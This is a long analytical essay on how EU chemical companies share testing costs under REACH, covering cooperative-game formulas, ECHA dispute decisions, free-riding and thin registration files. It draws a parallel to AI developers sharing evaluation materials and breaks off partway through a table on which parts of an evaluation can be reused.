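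The core usually contains many divisions. If one firm owns an item, the core allows the others to pay nothing for it, or any one of them to pay the full cost. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, picks a single division. It makes the most dissatisfied group as satisfied as possible, then does the same for the next most dissatisfied group, and so on. Béal and Deschamps compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off.

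The nucleolus is usually hard to compute, but not in data games. Dehez explains in *1-Convex Transferable Utility Games* that the core of such a game is either a single point or a regular shape, such as an equilateral triangle for three players, and that the nucleolus lies at its centre. For an item with one owner, the centre is the average of the extreme cases, so each of the other firms pays a 1/n share of the cost. The nucleolus therefore leads to the same communal fund as the Shapley value, but only for items with a single owner.

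Accountants can reach the same numbers another way. They first credit each firm with what its departure would cost the others. If firm 4 left the group in the table, the rest would have to spend 22 to replace its data, so its credit is 22. Firm 3 gets 4 for the second item. Firm 2 gets nothing because firm 3 also has the first item, and firm 1 gets nothing because it has nothing to take away. The credits total 26, which the four firms split equally, paying 6.5 each. According to Béal and colleagues, the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power company, used this method in the 1930s to share the cost of its dams.

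### Which solution is fairer

Under the nucleolus, firms 1 and 2 each pay 6.5, although firm 2 brings an item worth 6 and firm 1 brings nothing. Dehez and Tellone consider results like this unfair and prefer the Shapley value. In the abstract of their 2011 version, they describe the nucleolus as "less appropriate in the context of data sharing".

Their strongest case involves two firms that own almost the same data. Suppose ten firms need a set of studies worth a million euros. One firm owns all of them, a second owns all but one study worth 10,000 euros, and the other eight own none. Under the nucleolus, the firms pay only for that one study. The owner of the full set receives 9,000 euros, and each of the other nine firms pays 1,000, including the firm that brought studies worth 990,000. Under the Shapley value, the eight firms without data pay 100,000 euros each. The two owners receive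 405,000 and 395,000 euros, a difference equal to the value of the missing study.

Béal and Deschamps identify the principles that lead to the Shapley value and to the nucleolus, without choosing between them. Both solutions treat firms with the same data alike, and each gives the same result whether the firms negotiate over each study separately or over all of them at once. They differ on studies with several owners. The Shapley value follows from the principle that the price to a firm without a study should not depend on how many others own it, and the nucleolus from the principle that a study with more than one owner should not affect the payments. Béal and Deschamps report that combining both principles with the basic ones rules out any compensation.

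The refund rule matches the Shapley value rather than the nucleolus. Suppose that the three companies that paid 100,000 euros each for a study own it jointly. Under both the refund rule and the Shapley value, a fourth company would pay a quarter of the 300,000 euros, or 75,000, and each owner would receive 25,000. Under the nucleolus, the fourth company would get the study for nothing, because three firms already own it. The first three would then have good reason to regret paying, and other companies would have more reason to wait for others to pay.

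ECHA's guidance leaves more room for choice when two companies own separate studies of the same property. Suppose seven companies need the information, and two of them own equally good studies worth 210,000 euros each. One method in the guidance works like the Shapley value, so the five companies without a study pay 30,000 euros each and the two owners split the 150,000. Under another method, the group pays only for the key study, which is the one it considers most reliable and relevant. In a worked example of that method, the second owner neither pays nor receives anything, and the others divide the cost. With these figures, the five buyers would pay 35,000 euros each and the owner of the key study would receive all 175,000, so the second owner would have a strong interest in which study the group picked.

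### Where the model stops

The data game assumes that the firms have already agreed on replacement costs. Dehez and Tellone admit that reaching this agreement is the hardest part in practice, because a firm pays less, or receives more, when the group puts a higher value on its data. They also insist that the model uses what it would cost to reproduce the data today, whereas ECHA lets companies use what the owner originally spent. The formula still works with historical costs, but the payments then don't reflect what a firm saves by not repeating the study.

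Béal and Deschamps also acknowledge that the model treats the forum's membership as fixed. Real groups kept growing until 2018 and can still grow today. Rerunning the formula when a company joins is easy, as in the refund example, but the model does not explain who would pay first if everyone expected more companies to join. A follow-up by Béal and colleagues allows membership to vary. It compares the payments before and after a firm leaves, but only if the firm owns no study that the others lack, because the model assumes that the remaining firms have no gaps in their data.

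For the same reason, the model cannot predict whether anyone would commission a missing test. Dehez and Tellone treat the cost of the data as already spent and leave the firms to divide any new cost separately. This is a serious gap for the free-rider problem, where the worry is that no one will do the test. It would also matter to AI developers if the tests they wanted to share did not exist yet.

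The basic formula also assumes that every firm needs every item, so it would break the rule that companies pay only for data they have to submit. This is easier to fix, because the formula can be applied to each item separately. Suppose firm 1 in the first example is a small importer and does not need the fourth item, which costs 12. The other three firms share that item at 4 each, and all four share the rest as before. Firm 1 now pays 5 instead of 8, firm 2 pays 6, firm 3 pays 2, and firm 4 receives 13.

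Béal and Deschamps could not compare their theory with practice because they found no data on the methods that forums used. Since 2016 companies have had to record each year what they spent and what new registrants paid them, but the regulation only requires them to show these records to one another.

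## What happened when data holders and newcomers could not agree

A newcomer that could not agree terms with the existing registrants could ask ECHA for permission to refer, which lets a company rely on studies in someone else's registration without the owner's consent. ECHA decides whether to grant permission by looking at how the two sides negotiated, and it does not set the price.

A chemical company needs only permission to cite the study, because ECHA already has it on file. An AI developer would need a competitor's questions and instructions to run the test on its own model. An AI version of this remedy would therefore have to be more intrusive than the original, because it would require the competitor to hand over those materials.

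### From negotiation to permission

ECHA's *Decision on a dispute related to the sharing of data* (2021) describes a typical deadlock, with the names of the companies and the substance removed. In July 2019 the newcomer proposed that an independent expert decide whether the two companies' substances were similar enough to share data. By September they had chosen an expert. The existing registrant then insisted on a contract clause requiring data from samples free of solvents and additives. The newcomer refused to sign, arguing that the expert should decide which data were needed. The registrant rejected this in November, and the newcomer did not write again until the following July. When the newcomer gave up in January 2021, after 18 months, the companies had not begun to discuss studies or prices.

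The newcomer filed its claim on 19 January through a form on ECHA's website. According to ECHA's *Submit a dispute claim*, a claimant must upload its correspondence with the other side, including its warning that it would go to ECHA. ECHA then asks the other side for its evidence. ECHA's *Settling disputes arising from the failure to reach an agreement* (2021) explains that if none arrives by the deadline, ECHA decides on the claimant's evidence alone. ECHA has one month to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the other side. In this case, both sides had sent their evidence by 16 February, and ECHA decided on 11 March.

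ECHA asked whether each company had made "every effort" to reach an agreement. This meant negotiating in good faith, answering the other side's arguments, looking for ways around a deadlock and filing a claim only when everything else had failed. ECHA found that the newcomer had met this standard but the registrant had not, because the registrant kept repeating its demand without answering the newcomer's objections. ECHA did not hold the newcomer's almost nine months of silence against it.

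ECHA gave the newcomer permission but would revoke it unless the newcomer paid the registrant a share of the costs and sent ECHA proof by 11 May. If the registrant thought the payment too small, it could hand over the full study report and sue in a national court for an equal share of the costs. By late 2020, no data owner was known to have brought such a claim. Either company could also appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal within three months.

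Members of the forums had used a slightly different procedure, which covered only studies on vertebrate animals. The newcomer did not have to pay before using the permission, so an owner might have had to sue for everything it was owed. But an owner that refused to share such a study, or to prove what it had cost, could not register the substance itself until it did so. This bar had no effect on an owner that had already registered, and in those cases ECHA instead gave the newcomer permission to refer to the study.

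### ECHA's record

ECHA's published tables list 131 decisions between October 2010 and January 2024, after removing five that appear twice. Claimants won about two-thirds of them.

| Period | Decisions | For the claimant | Against the claimant | Inadmissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 23 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| 2014–2016 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 2017–2018 | 59 | 43 | 16 | 0 |
| 2019–2021 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
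| 2022–January 2024 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 131 | 88 | 41 | 2 |

The tables seem incomplete. They omit eleven decisions from 2017 and 2018 that later went to the Board of Appeal. ECHA had found for the claimants in one and against them in ten. Adding all eleven would lower the claimants' success rate for those two years from 73% to 63%, although the Board later overturned all ten refusals.

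ECHA rejected most of the early claims. In *ECHA Releases Data Sharing Dispute Decisions under REACH and BPR* (2014), the law firm Bergeson & Campbell examined the first 25 published decisions and found that claimants usually lost because they had filed too soon or argued too vaguely. One went to ECHA 12 days after first asking for a cost breakdown. Another still had a year and a half before its registration deadline. Others complained that a price was high without challenging any particular item. ECHA was inconsistent about how early companies should start negotiating, advising six to twelve months before a deadline in one decision but accepting four months in others.

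The results were more even from 2014 to 2016, when ECHA ruled in favour of nine of 16 claimants. After that, claimants won most of the time. They may have learned from the published decisions how to prepare a case, and from 2016 they could also cite the detailed cost rules described in the previous section.

A favourable decision did not always lead to access. Five of the 14 that ECHA issued from 2019 to 2021 closed without a final permission, as did nine of the 14 it has issued since. In these cases the claimant either sent no proof of payment or withdrew the dispute. Some claimants may have reached an agreement with the registrant after ECHA sided with them, and others may have decided that the substance was not worth the money, but the tables do not distinguish between the two.

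Formal disputes were rare. ECHA received 33,363 registration files for the 2018 deadline, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation, but ECHA's tables show only 59 dispute decisions for 2017 and 2018 together. Other companies may still have been unhappy with what they paid. A small importer with a deadline in three months might well pay an inflated price rather than spend those months collecting evidence for ECHA.

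### What the claimants complained about

ECHA attaches keywords to each decision, which give a rough idea of what went wrong. Among the 43 decisions for claimants in 2017 and 2018:

- 37 mention costs or cost-sharing terms that were missing, unclear or unjustified;
- 22 mention delays or a lead registrant that did not reply;
- five mention the lack of a refund mechanism;
- four mention surcharges or annual price increases.

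Many decisions fall into more than one group, and not all are independent. Five have the same date and keywords, so they probably come from one dispute over several substances.

Most of these claimants won because they could not find out what they were paying for, or could not get an answer at all. This is partly because ECHA can see from emails that nobody sent a cost breakdown, but cannot judge from them whether 50,000 euros is too much for a set of studies.

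The record also leaves out one side's grievances almost entirely. A claimant can win only permission to refer to the data, so only companies that want access have a reason to file. A registrant cannot ask ECHA to make a competitor contribute to a new test, or to punish one that joined only after others had finished the file. The tables are therefore good evidence of hold-up by data owners but provide almost no evidence about free-riding. They also omit companies that paid an unfair price or left the market without complaining.

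### What "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" means

The Board of Appeal gave its fullest explanation of these words in a dispute over Acid Orange 7, a dye. The case, A-010-2017, ended with ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2019). The Board defined the three requirements as follows:

- **Transparent:** the registrant must explain clearly which information it is sharing, how it worked out the cost of producing that information and of preparing the registration, and how the companies will divide these costs.
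- **Fair:** a newcomer pays only a share of the actual costs of the information that it needs for its own registration. A cost is actual if someone can prove it or estimate it.
- **Non-discriminatory:** the registrant must treat companies in comparable situations alike, and companies in different situations differently, unless it has an objective reason not to.

The Board checks transparency first, since nobody can judge whether unclear terms are fair.

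The lead registrant for Acid Orange 7 was REACH & Colours, a Hungarian company whose Italian namesake managed the forums for more than 500 other dyes. A group of dye companies, most of them Italian, wanted to register the dye at between one and ten tonnes a year. The two sides negotiated from November 2012 to April 2017 and still disagreed about four things. The dye companies took the dispute to ECHA. It gave them permission to refer to four animal studies, and REACH & Colours appealed that decision.

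The dye companies had asked for the titles and authors of the studies. REACH & Colours had sent a table with the year, test method and reliability score of each, and argued that this was enough for a newcomer to know what it was buying. The Board disagreed. Without a title, a company cannot tell whether it already has the study, could get it from someone else or is paying the right price for it. Naming a study also does the owner no harm, because a newcomer still cannot use it without permission.

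REACH & Colours had recorded its administrative hours by activity and said it could not separate them by dye. The Board accepted this as transparent because the company was registering 500 dyes at once. But the bill was unfair because it included work the newcomers did not need. This included managing the consortium, which they did not belong to, and carrying out a chemical safety assessment, which REACH does not require below ten tonnes.

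REACH & Colours also added 8% to the price of a letter of access for each year that a company waited. A five-year wait would add about 4,000 euros to a letter priced at 10,000. Its reasons included inflation, the cost of money and the profit it could have made by investing the money elsewhere. It also wanted to encourage companies to pay early. It had based the 8% on the interest rate in an EU law against late payment of commercial debts.

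The Board found that the surcharge was clear but unfair, because REACH & Colours had not put a figure on any of these costs or shown how they added up to 8%. The interest rate it had adopted was meant to deter late payment and was unrelated to the cost of registering a dye. The surcharge was also discriminatory because REACH & Colours passed the proceeds back to earlier registrants, so the first company would receive a share from every later one and the last would receive nothing. Encouraging early payment could not justify this unequal treatment, since it is not a cost.

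The last dispute was over a 15% surcharge on the value of each study. REACH & Colours first halved the value, because buyers could use the study only for REACH, and then added 15% of the full value. A study worth 100,000 euros was therefore counted as 65,000. The surcharge was supposed to cover the risk that the results would harm sales of the dye, the work of supervising and summarising the studies, and the risk that a test would prove inconclusive.

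The Board rejected all three reasons. It called the danger to sales hypothetical and said it was not a cost. Charging for supervision and summaries risked counting the same work twice. There was no longer any risk of an inconclusive test, because the studies already existed, most from before REACH.

The ruling is somewhat narrower than the rule lawyers often cite it for, that risk premiums and annual surcharges are not actual costs. The Board left open whether a registrant could charge for inflation or interest if it calculated them properly. It also did not have to decide the case of a company that had paid for a new test without knowing whether it would work. It noted that a national court, when setting the final payment, could still include the costs REACH & Colours wanted to recover.

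### Whether a difficult negotiator can still win

In 2020 the Board had to decide what happens when the registrant's terms are unlawful but the newcomer has also behaved badly. Tecnofluid, an Italian company, had applied for permission to refer to studies on nine substances. ECHA refused all nine applications on 25 May 2018, six days before the last registration deadline. In eight of the cases, ECHA accepted that the registrants had failed to itemise their data and costs properly, but it weighed this against Tecnofluid's conduct and concluded that the company did not really intend to reach an agreement.

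The ECHA Board of Appeal (2020) overturned the eight refusals in cases A-014-2018 to A-021-2018. It pointed out that REACH gives existing registrants a lot of power over a newcomer, who needs their animal studies and may not repeat them. If the newcomer also had to prove its good intentions before ECHA would help, the registrants could drag out the negotiations until it accepted unfair terms. The Board therefore ruled that, whatever the newcomer's motives, ECHA must grant permission whenever a registrant sticks to terms that are not transparent, fair and non-discriminatory despite the newcomer's objections.

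In the ninth case, A-013-2018, the ECHA Board of Appeal (2020) ruled that exempting all affiliates of existing registrants from paying was discriminatory. Suppose ten companies need a study worth 100,000 euros, and five of them are subsidiaries of one corporation that is already paying. If the subsidiaries are exempt, the other five companies pay 20,000 euros each instead of 10,000. The Board would have allowed an exemption for a particular affiliate if there was a good reason for it.

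Tecnofluid and the registrant had also disagreed about how to divide the cost of studies used for seven related substances. The registrant wanted to divide it by the number of companies using each study. Tecnofluid, which needed only one of the substances, wanted to divide it first by substance and then by company. The Board considered both methods fair and left the choice to a national court. The fairness requirement excludes improper charges, but two companies can both meet it and still propose very different prices.

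The dye companies returned with a similar complaint about many other dyes. REACH & Colours had refused to send an itemised list of costs until each company proved which dyes it meant to register. The ECHA Board of Appeal (2020) ruled in December 2020, in case A-005-2019, that REACH & Colours had to send the list first, because a company may need to know the price before it can decide whether to register.

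These rulings took a long time. Tecnofluid applied in December 2017 and won in July 2020, but the case then had to go back to ECHA for eight of its substances. ECHA was also slow to change its language. In March 2021, three months after the Board had criticised it for judging the dye companies by their behaviour, ECHA issued its decision on the dispute over the independent expert. The newcomer won, but the decision still required companies to "exhaust all possible efforts" before filing a claim.

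### The American alternative

American pesticide law handles the same conflict differently. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and a later applicant may rely on an earlier company's data. But the company that first registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its supporting data for ten years, during which a competitor must get that company's permission or produce its own data.

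Anyone can use other data, or the same data once the exclusive period is over, by offering to pay the owner. The duty to pay lasts until 15 years after the owner submitted the data. If the two companies have not agreed on a price within 90 days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. The EPA does not delay the newcomer's registration during the dispute. A newcomer that refuses to take part in the arbitration or to pay the award can lose its registration, and an owner that refuses to take part loses its right to compensation. Courts can review the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

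The Act has no formula for the amount, so arbitrators can award more than a share of the testing costs. In an early case described by the US Supreme Court in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), they awarded Stauffer Chemical half of its direct testing costs, plus a royalty on PPG Industries' sales of the product from 1983 to 1992. An equal split between two companies under REACH would also give half. But the royalty gave Stauffer a share of the data's value to its competitor, which is hard to reconcile with the Board of Appeal's rule that newcomers pay only for actual costs. If the tests had cost $2 million and PPG had sold $50 million of the product, a 2% royalty would have doubled its payment from $1 million to $2 million.

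FIFRA is better than REACH for the company that tested first. It gives that company a period of exclusive use of its data, a price set by someone with the power to set it, and a serious penalty for a newcomer that does not pay. Under REACH, the same company may receive a payment it considers too small and then have to sue for the rest.

The American design also lets newcomers start selling before the price of the data is settled, but only once the exclusive period ends. During that period, which lasts up to ten years, a newcomer without the owner's permission has to wait or repeat the tests. EU lawmakers could not have adopted the same rule for animal studies without giving up one of their main reasons for making companies share data, which was to avoid repeating tests on animals.

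## How chemical firms free-rode, and what limited it

ECHA's dispute decisions record little free-riding because only companies seeking access to data could bring a claim. Better evidence comes from when companies registered, the quality of their files and a long quarrel about charcoal. Companies rarely avoided paying by staying out of a joint registration, but many groups seem to have submitted too little data in their joint files.

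### Why it paid to wait

Suppose a company pays C for a study and k other companies join later. Under the refund rule, they all end up paying equal shares, so the first company's final cost is C/(k+1). But it does not know k when it orders the study. Its expected cost is:

**C × E[1/(k+1)], which is at least C/(1+E[k])**

E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. The formula means that a company does worse, on average, when the number of others joining is uncertain than it would if the average number were certain to join.

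For example, a company pays for a study that costs 300,000 euros, and either eight others will join or none will, with equal chances. Its final share will be either 33,333 euros or the full 300,000, which average 166,667. That is far more than the 60,000 euros it would pay if the average number of newcomers, four, joined. The first newcomer would save it 150,000 euros and the eighth only about 4,000, so the savings from having many newcomers don't offset the risk of having none.

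A company that waits can first see whether the market is worth entering. Suppose our company is one of the eight that join only if the solvent sells well. It pays 33,333 euros if the solvent sells and nothing if it does not, or 16,667 euros on average. Waiting therefore saves it an average of 150,000 euros, as long as someone else goes first. In general, the average saving is the chance that the market fails multiplied by the cost the first company would then bear.

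But a company that waits loses the profit it could have made in the meantime. If it expects that profit to be less than 150,000 euros, it should wait. The other companies can make the same calculation, and if they all wait, nobody orders the study.

A risk premium could make going first cost no more on average than waiting, but in this example each of the eight later companies would have to pay 66,667 euros, twice an equal share. The first company would collect 533,333 euros for a 300,000-euro study whenever the solvent sold well. That would be hard to defend under rules that limit newcomers to a share of actual costs. The Board of Appeal rejected even a 15% surcharge in the dye case, although the studies in that case already existed.

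### What the deadlines changed

A company that had pre-registered a substance could keep selling it until its registration deadline, so it lost no sales by waiting. A company earning 200,000 euros a year from a solvent therefore had little reason to pay for a study early, but it would lose all of that income if it had not paid by the deadline.

The number of first-time registration files rose and fell accordingly. These figures come from ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016), a five-yearly review that also covers the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals:

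| Year | First-time files |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 54 |
| 2009 | 429 |
| 2010 (deadline) | 22,647 |
| 2011 | 3,821 |
| 2012 | 2,788 |
| 2013 (deadline) | 10,209 |
| 2014 | 2,816 |
| 2015 | 3,304 |

The 2018 deadline brought another rush of registrations. This does not prove that companies were waiting for one another, because deadlines cause rushes even when nobody can free-ride, and a file takes a long time to prepare. But ECHA also expected most companies with a 2018 deadline to put off deciding whether to register until late 2016 or 2017.

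The staggered deadlines also determined who registered first. The largest producers had to register in 2010 and could not wait for small importers, whose deadlines were three or eight years later. They also had the most sales to lose. The small importers could wait, but they then had to pay for access to the finished file. Some companies could postpone an early deadline by producing less, but ECHA noted that this would not work in 2018 because there was no later deadline.

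This works only if companies believe the deadline will hold. Britain is introducing its own version of REACH, and SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that in December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move the deadlines from October 2026, 2028 and 2030 to October 2029, 2030 and 2031. A company that had already bought data for the first deadline would have spent its money up to three years early, while a competitor that had waited would have lost nothing.

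### Silent members and unpaid organisers

Most forum members never answered messages, but they were usually not free-riding, because a company that never registered gained no right to sell the substance, and one that later bought a letter of access paid for the data. Their silence mainly made it hard to estimate how many companies would eventually share the cost.

ECHA also received an average of more than 19,000 late pre-registrations a year from 2011 to 2015. In summer 2015, Germany's REACH helpdesk emailed about 5,900 pre-registered companies to remind them of the 2018 deadline, and more than 10% of the messages bounced.

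Free-riding is clearer in the case of the volunteer facilitators, who worked unpaid. Lead registrants were better placed to recover what they spent. Tilling, Wilson and Farr (2016) say in *REACH Regulation 2006*, a lawyers' note on the charcoal case, that a lead registrant can usually expect to recoup some of the cost of studies by selling letters of access.

Administrative work was harder to charge for. In the disputes that reached ECHA, administrative costs averaged around 30% of the total in 2010 and more than 40% in 2013. These shares may not be typical, because ECHA saw only the cases in which the two sides disagreed. The organisers may have done much work that others were reluctant to pay for, or they may have overcharged.

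Smaller companies often paid consultants to take part for them. Mariano Alessio Verni, who coordinated a consortium for potassium phosphites, told ECHA in 2012 that both lead registrants and members did this. The consultants then negotiated with each other, and they had different ways of working out which data were missing. Verni said this made the consortium very hard to manage.

### Registering alone: the charcoal case

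REACheck Solutions, a German company, registered charcoal as lead registrant in November 2010. It said it alone owned the rights to the studies in the file. In March 2013 it complained to ECHA that other companies were registering charcoal separately. According to REACheck, some had used information from its file, and others had submitted files with no real content. ECHA replied that it had no legal basis to revoke the registrations and that REACheck could consider suing for breach of copyright in national courts.

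Three months later, a Bulgarian company called Nikimol told ECHA that it wanted to register charcoal. ECHA answered on 8 July that all registrants of a substance had to register jointly, and told REACheck about Nikimol. On 10 July REACheck wrote to Nikimol, offering to provide its animal studies immediately and send details of the joint submission. There is no record of a reply. Nikimol filed a separate registration on 16 July, for between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and ECHA accepted it three days later.

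ECHA's check was fully automated. The software could detect whether each required field contained text, but not whether the text was meaningful. Nikimol insisted that its file was complete, but ECHA later conceded that the file contained text that "clearly does not satisfy the information requirements".

More companies followed. REACheck had counted nine separate registrations when it first complained. The number rose to 34 during the written stage of its appeal and to 111 by the hearing in October 2015.

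The harm to the joint registrants could be large even if each outsider saved little. Suppose ten companies had shared a charcoal file that cost 300,000 euros, paying 30,000 each. If the other 111 had joined and needed the same data, all 121 would have paid about 2,500 euros each. By staying out, each of the 111 would have saved about 2,500 euros, but together they would have added about 27,500 to each of the ten companies' bills.

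In March 2016 the ECHA Board of Appeal annulled the decision to accept Nikimol's file. Nikimol had argued that it did not need REACheck's studies and that a joint submission would be disproportionately expensive. The Board replied that a company with such objections could submit its own data, but only within the joint registration.

ECHA had defended its software by pointing out that REACH forbids the agency to assess data quality during this check. The Board held that ECHA could still check whether the required information was there. But ECHA had to tell Nikimol what was missing and set a deadline, and Nikimol would keep its original registration date if it met the deadline.

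ECHA then began to re-check the separate charcoal files and prepared to do the same for other substances, according to AgroPages' *ECHA to review completeness of registrations* (2016). It also added manual checks to its automated check, partly to catch companies that filled the fields with irrelevant text. Companies that did not supply the missing information could lose their registration and with it their right to sell.

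REACheck still could not make everyone buy its data. Another of its appeals over charcoal, decided in March 2018, established that any company declaring a complete opt-out was entitled to a token. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Summary of Decision of 23 March 2018 of the Board of Appeal* (2018), the Board considered the opt-out a narrow exception and expected ECHA to check such files for abuse.

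### How common separate registration was

Very few companies did what Nikimol did. In its 2016 report, ECHA found that about 2% of substances with full registrations, and about 3% of those registered as intermediates, had a registrant completely outside the joint submission. These cases involved 693 files, at a time when ECHA had received more than 54,000. If all 111 charcoal files were among the 244 separate full registrations ECHA counted, charcoal accounted for almost half of those registrations.

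Nearly all companies registered jointly, even in the years when ECHA's software would have let them file alone. A company that meant to file honestly had little to gain from filing alone, because buying a share of a study is usually cheaper than paying for a whole one. Filing alone mainly suited companies that already had their own data or were willing to submit an almost empty file.

ECHA also recorded 1,075 cases in which companies stayed in the joint registration but lawfully submitted some or all of their information separately. Companies cited disagreement with the lead registrant's choice of information in 72% of these cases, cost in only 20%, and confidentiality in 8%. But a company that mainly wanted to save money could also have cited disagreement.

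Companies that never register may be a bigger problem. *REACH Regulation* (2026), a Council of the EU background note for environment ministers, reports on a recent enforcement project in which inspectors carried out 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in the imported mixtures they checked lacked the required registration. The project was targeted, so the rate for all imports may be lower. But the importers of the unregistered substances paid for neither the studies nor the administration, and they competed with companies that had paid for both.

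### Files that nobody updated

The threat of losing access to the market gave companies a strong reason to register but a much weaker one to keep their files up to date. REACH requires them to add relevant new information on their own initiative, yet by 2016 they had never updated 64% of the registrations submitted since 2008, or about 29,000 files. More than 30% of the updates ECHA received followed one of its letter campaigns, and another 8% followed regulatory decisions. *No data, no market* (2023), a paper by the environmental campaign group ClientEarth, cites a later ECHA figure that only 10% of registrations are updated each year.

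A file can become outdated when companies find new uses for a substance or researchers discover new hazards, but an old file is not necessarily a bad one, since properties such as a solvent's boiling point do not change. According to Hammon, in *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*, a study commissioned by ECHA found that companies neglected their files because they did not know they had to update them, were unsure who was responsible, or in many cases lacked the resources.

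Confusion about responsibility can lead to free-riding, though ignorance alone is not free-riding. Suppose a new paper links a solvent with 20 registrants to nerve damage. The other 19 can leave it to the lead registrant to revise the shared file. The lead would have to do the work and then collect money from them, even though they are already free to sell the solvent.

### Thin files

A group can also save money together by submitting too little data. Suppose ten companies need a study that costs 300,000 euros, but instead pay a consultant 30,000 euros to argue, on weak grounds, that results from a similar substance make the study unnecessary. Each company pays 3,000 euros instead of 30,000. No member has cheated another, so none has a reason to complain. This harms the workers and customers who never learn about a hazard.

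Splitting the cost fairly does nothing to prevent this. Let C be the cost of the proper study, c the cost of the thin file, and p the chance that ECHA later checks the file and orders the study. F is any penalty on top, such as a fine or lost sales. The thin file is cheaper for the group if:

**c + p(C + F) < C**

With no penalty, the thin file in the example is cheaper unless the chance of a check is above 90%. Splitting the cost among the companies changes what each one pays but not which choice is cheaper. If the chance of a check is 5%, the penalty would have to be 5.1 million euros to cancel the group's expected gain from a thin file. AI developers who split the cost of testing would have the same incentive to choose an undemanding test.

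For most substances, the chance of a check in any one year was low. CIRS, a consultancy, reports that ECHA checked 286 registrations for legal compliance in 2018, when companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Even if every check was on a different substance, ECHA checked little more than 1% of them that year. It concentrated on substances it suspected of being dangerous, so those were more likely to be checked.

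ECHA asked for more information in 211 of the 286 cases, or 74%. It said that important safety information was missing from most of the files it checked, as in earlier years. ECHA did not choose the files at random, so the share among all files could differ. It also adopted 274 final decisions in 2018, with 888 requests for information, but these seem to include decisions on tests that companies had proposed themselves.

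Most companies supplied the missing information once ECHA asked for it. This is good for safety, but it also means a group could submit an incomplete file, wait to see whether ECHA noticed, and often pay no more than it should have paid at the start.

ECHA's automated screening gives a broader picture. The table shows the percentage of files that passed each type of screening:

| Information screened | 2010 | 2015 |
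|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97% | 96% |
| Uses of intermediates | 58% | 91% |
| Substance identity | 55% | 68% |
| Hazard data | 28% | 37% |

The descriptions of uses improved most, largely after ECHA wrote to companies about them in 2012. Rewriting a description is cheap, but filling a gap in the hazard data may require a new study, and the pass rate for hazard data rose by only nine percentage points in five years. Cost may not fully explain the difference, because hazard data are also harder to get right, and ECHA later planned to revise the measure.

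Outside reviewers had also found systematic deficiencies. ECHA's report cites a 2015 workshop on gaps in the registration data, held by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). ClientEarth, citing the European Environment Agency, says that perhaps 500 of about 26,000 registered substances are "truly studied, tracked and understood". REACH requires much less than that, so the files for the other 25,500 may still comply.

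Not all thin files were attempts to save money, either. ECHA listed poor justifications for avoiding animal tests among the files' main weaknesses, but REACH requires companies to test on animals only as a last resort. A company that argues against a new rat study may be following the law, saving money or both, and the file alone may not show which.

### Why the completeness check missed them

Even after the charcoal ruling, the completeness check that every registration goes through could catch only missing information. ECHA could not reject a file at that stage for a badly done study or a weak argument for omitting a study. It can find those faults in a compliance check, but most files do not get one in a given year.

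The two checks had different results. ECHA rejected only about 1% of the files submitted for the 2018 deadline, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA grants over 32,000 registration numbers*. In the same year, it asked for more information in 74% of its compliance checks. The checks covered different files, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a company could pass the first check with a file that would fail the second.

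Once ECHA found a fault, it depended on national authorities to enforce its decisions. According to the 2016 report, companies that had ignored an ECHA decision corrected their files without formal enforcement action in about half of cases. The report called for stronger and more consistent enforcement across the EU.

### Studies commissioned by ECHA

If companies will not pay for a good study, a public body could commission it. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) now lets ECHA commission studies to help apply chemicals law, develop policy or investigate emerging risks. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the European Commission can also ask ECHA to have evidence verified. Companies must supply samples of their substances free of charge, and ECHA must publish the results on a new common data platform.

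ECHA can use this new power only when it cannot get the results through existing law, which already lets it order registrants to fill gaps in their files. Companies must still prove that they comply. Without these limits, a group could leave an expensive study out of its file and hope that ECHA would commission it. The power is therefore more useful for questions that no registrant has a duty to answer, such as how exposure to several chemicals at once affects people.

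From late 2027, the regulation will also require companies and laboratories to notify ECHA of the studies they commission to meet legal requirements. This should make it harder for a company to leave out a study because it dislikes the result. But a group that never commissions the study has nothing to notify. Countries must set penalties for failing to notify, although a company that fails to notify does not lose its right to sell under this regulation.

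### The abandoned revision

The EU had planned to deal with poor registration files by revising REACH. The Commission announced the revision in October 2020, and its aims included making files more compliant and tightening control of imports. ClientEarth wanted companies to update their files at least every two years.

The Commission postponed the proposal several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft laws, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the reform was suspended, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*. Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it.

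The Commission now plans smaller changes through comitology, in which committees of national officials vote on detailed rules. It has also promised stronger enforcement against illegal imports. The June background note suggested the committees could update the data requirements for registration and simplify how REACH works in practice.

In November 2026, ministers approved a separate law to simplify the rules on chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) does not list REACH among the three areas.

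## Which parts of an AI evaluation can be shared

Members of the chemical forums shared finished results, but AI developers could rarely do so because each has a different model. They could instead share the materials for a test, such as its questions and the human scores for comparison, and each run the test on their own model. The savings would depend on how much of an evaluation can be reused across models and what each part costs.

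### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its new model could help a beginner with laboratory work. This evaluation has eight parts. The judgments in the table are inferences from published accounts of how developers and evaluators work.

| Part | Can another developer reuse it? | What reuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Yes | Occasional updates by experts |
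| Task set | Yes, until it leaks or becomes too easy | Secure storage, and adapting the tasks to another company's software |
| Grading | The answer key or marking scheme only | Marking each model's answers |
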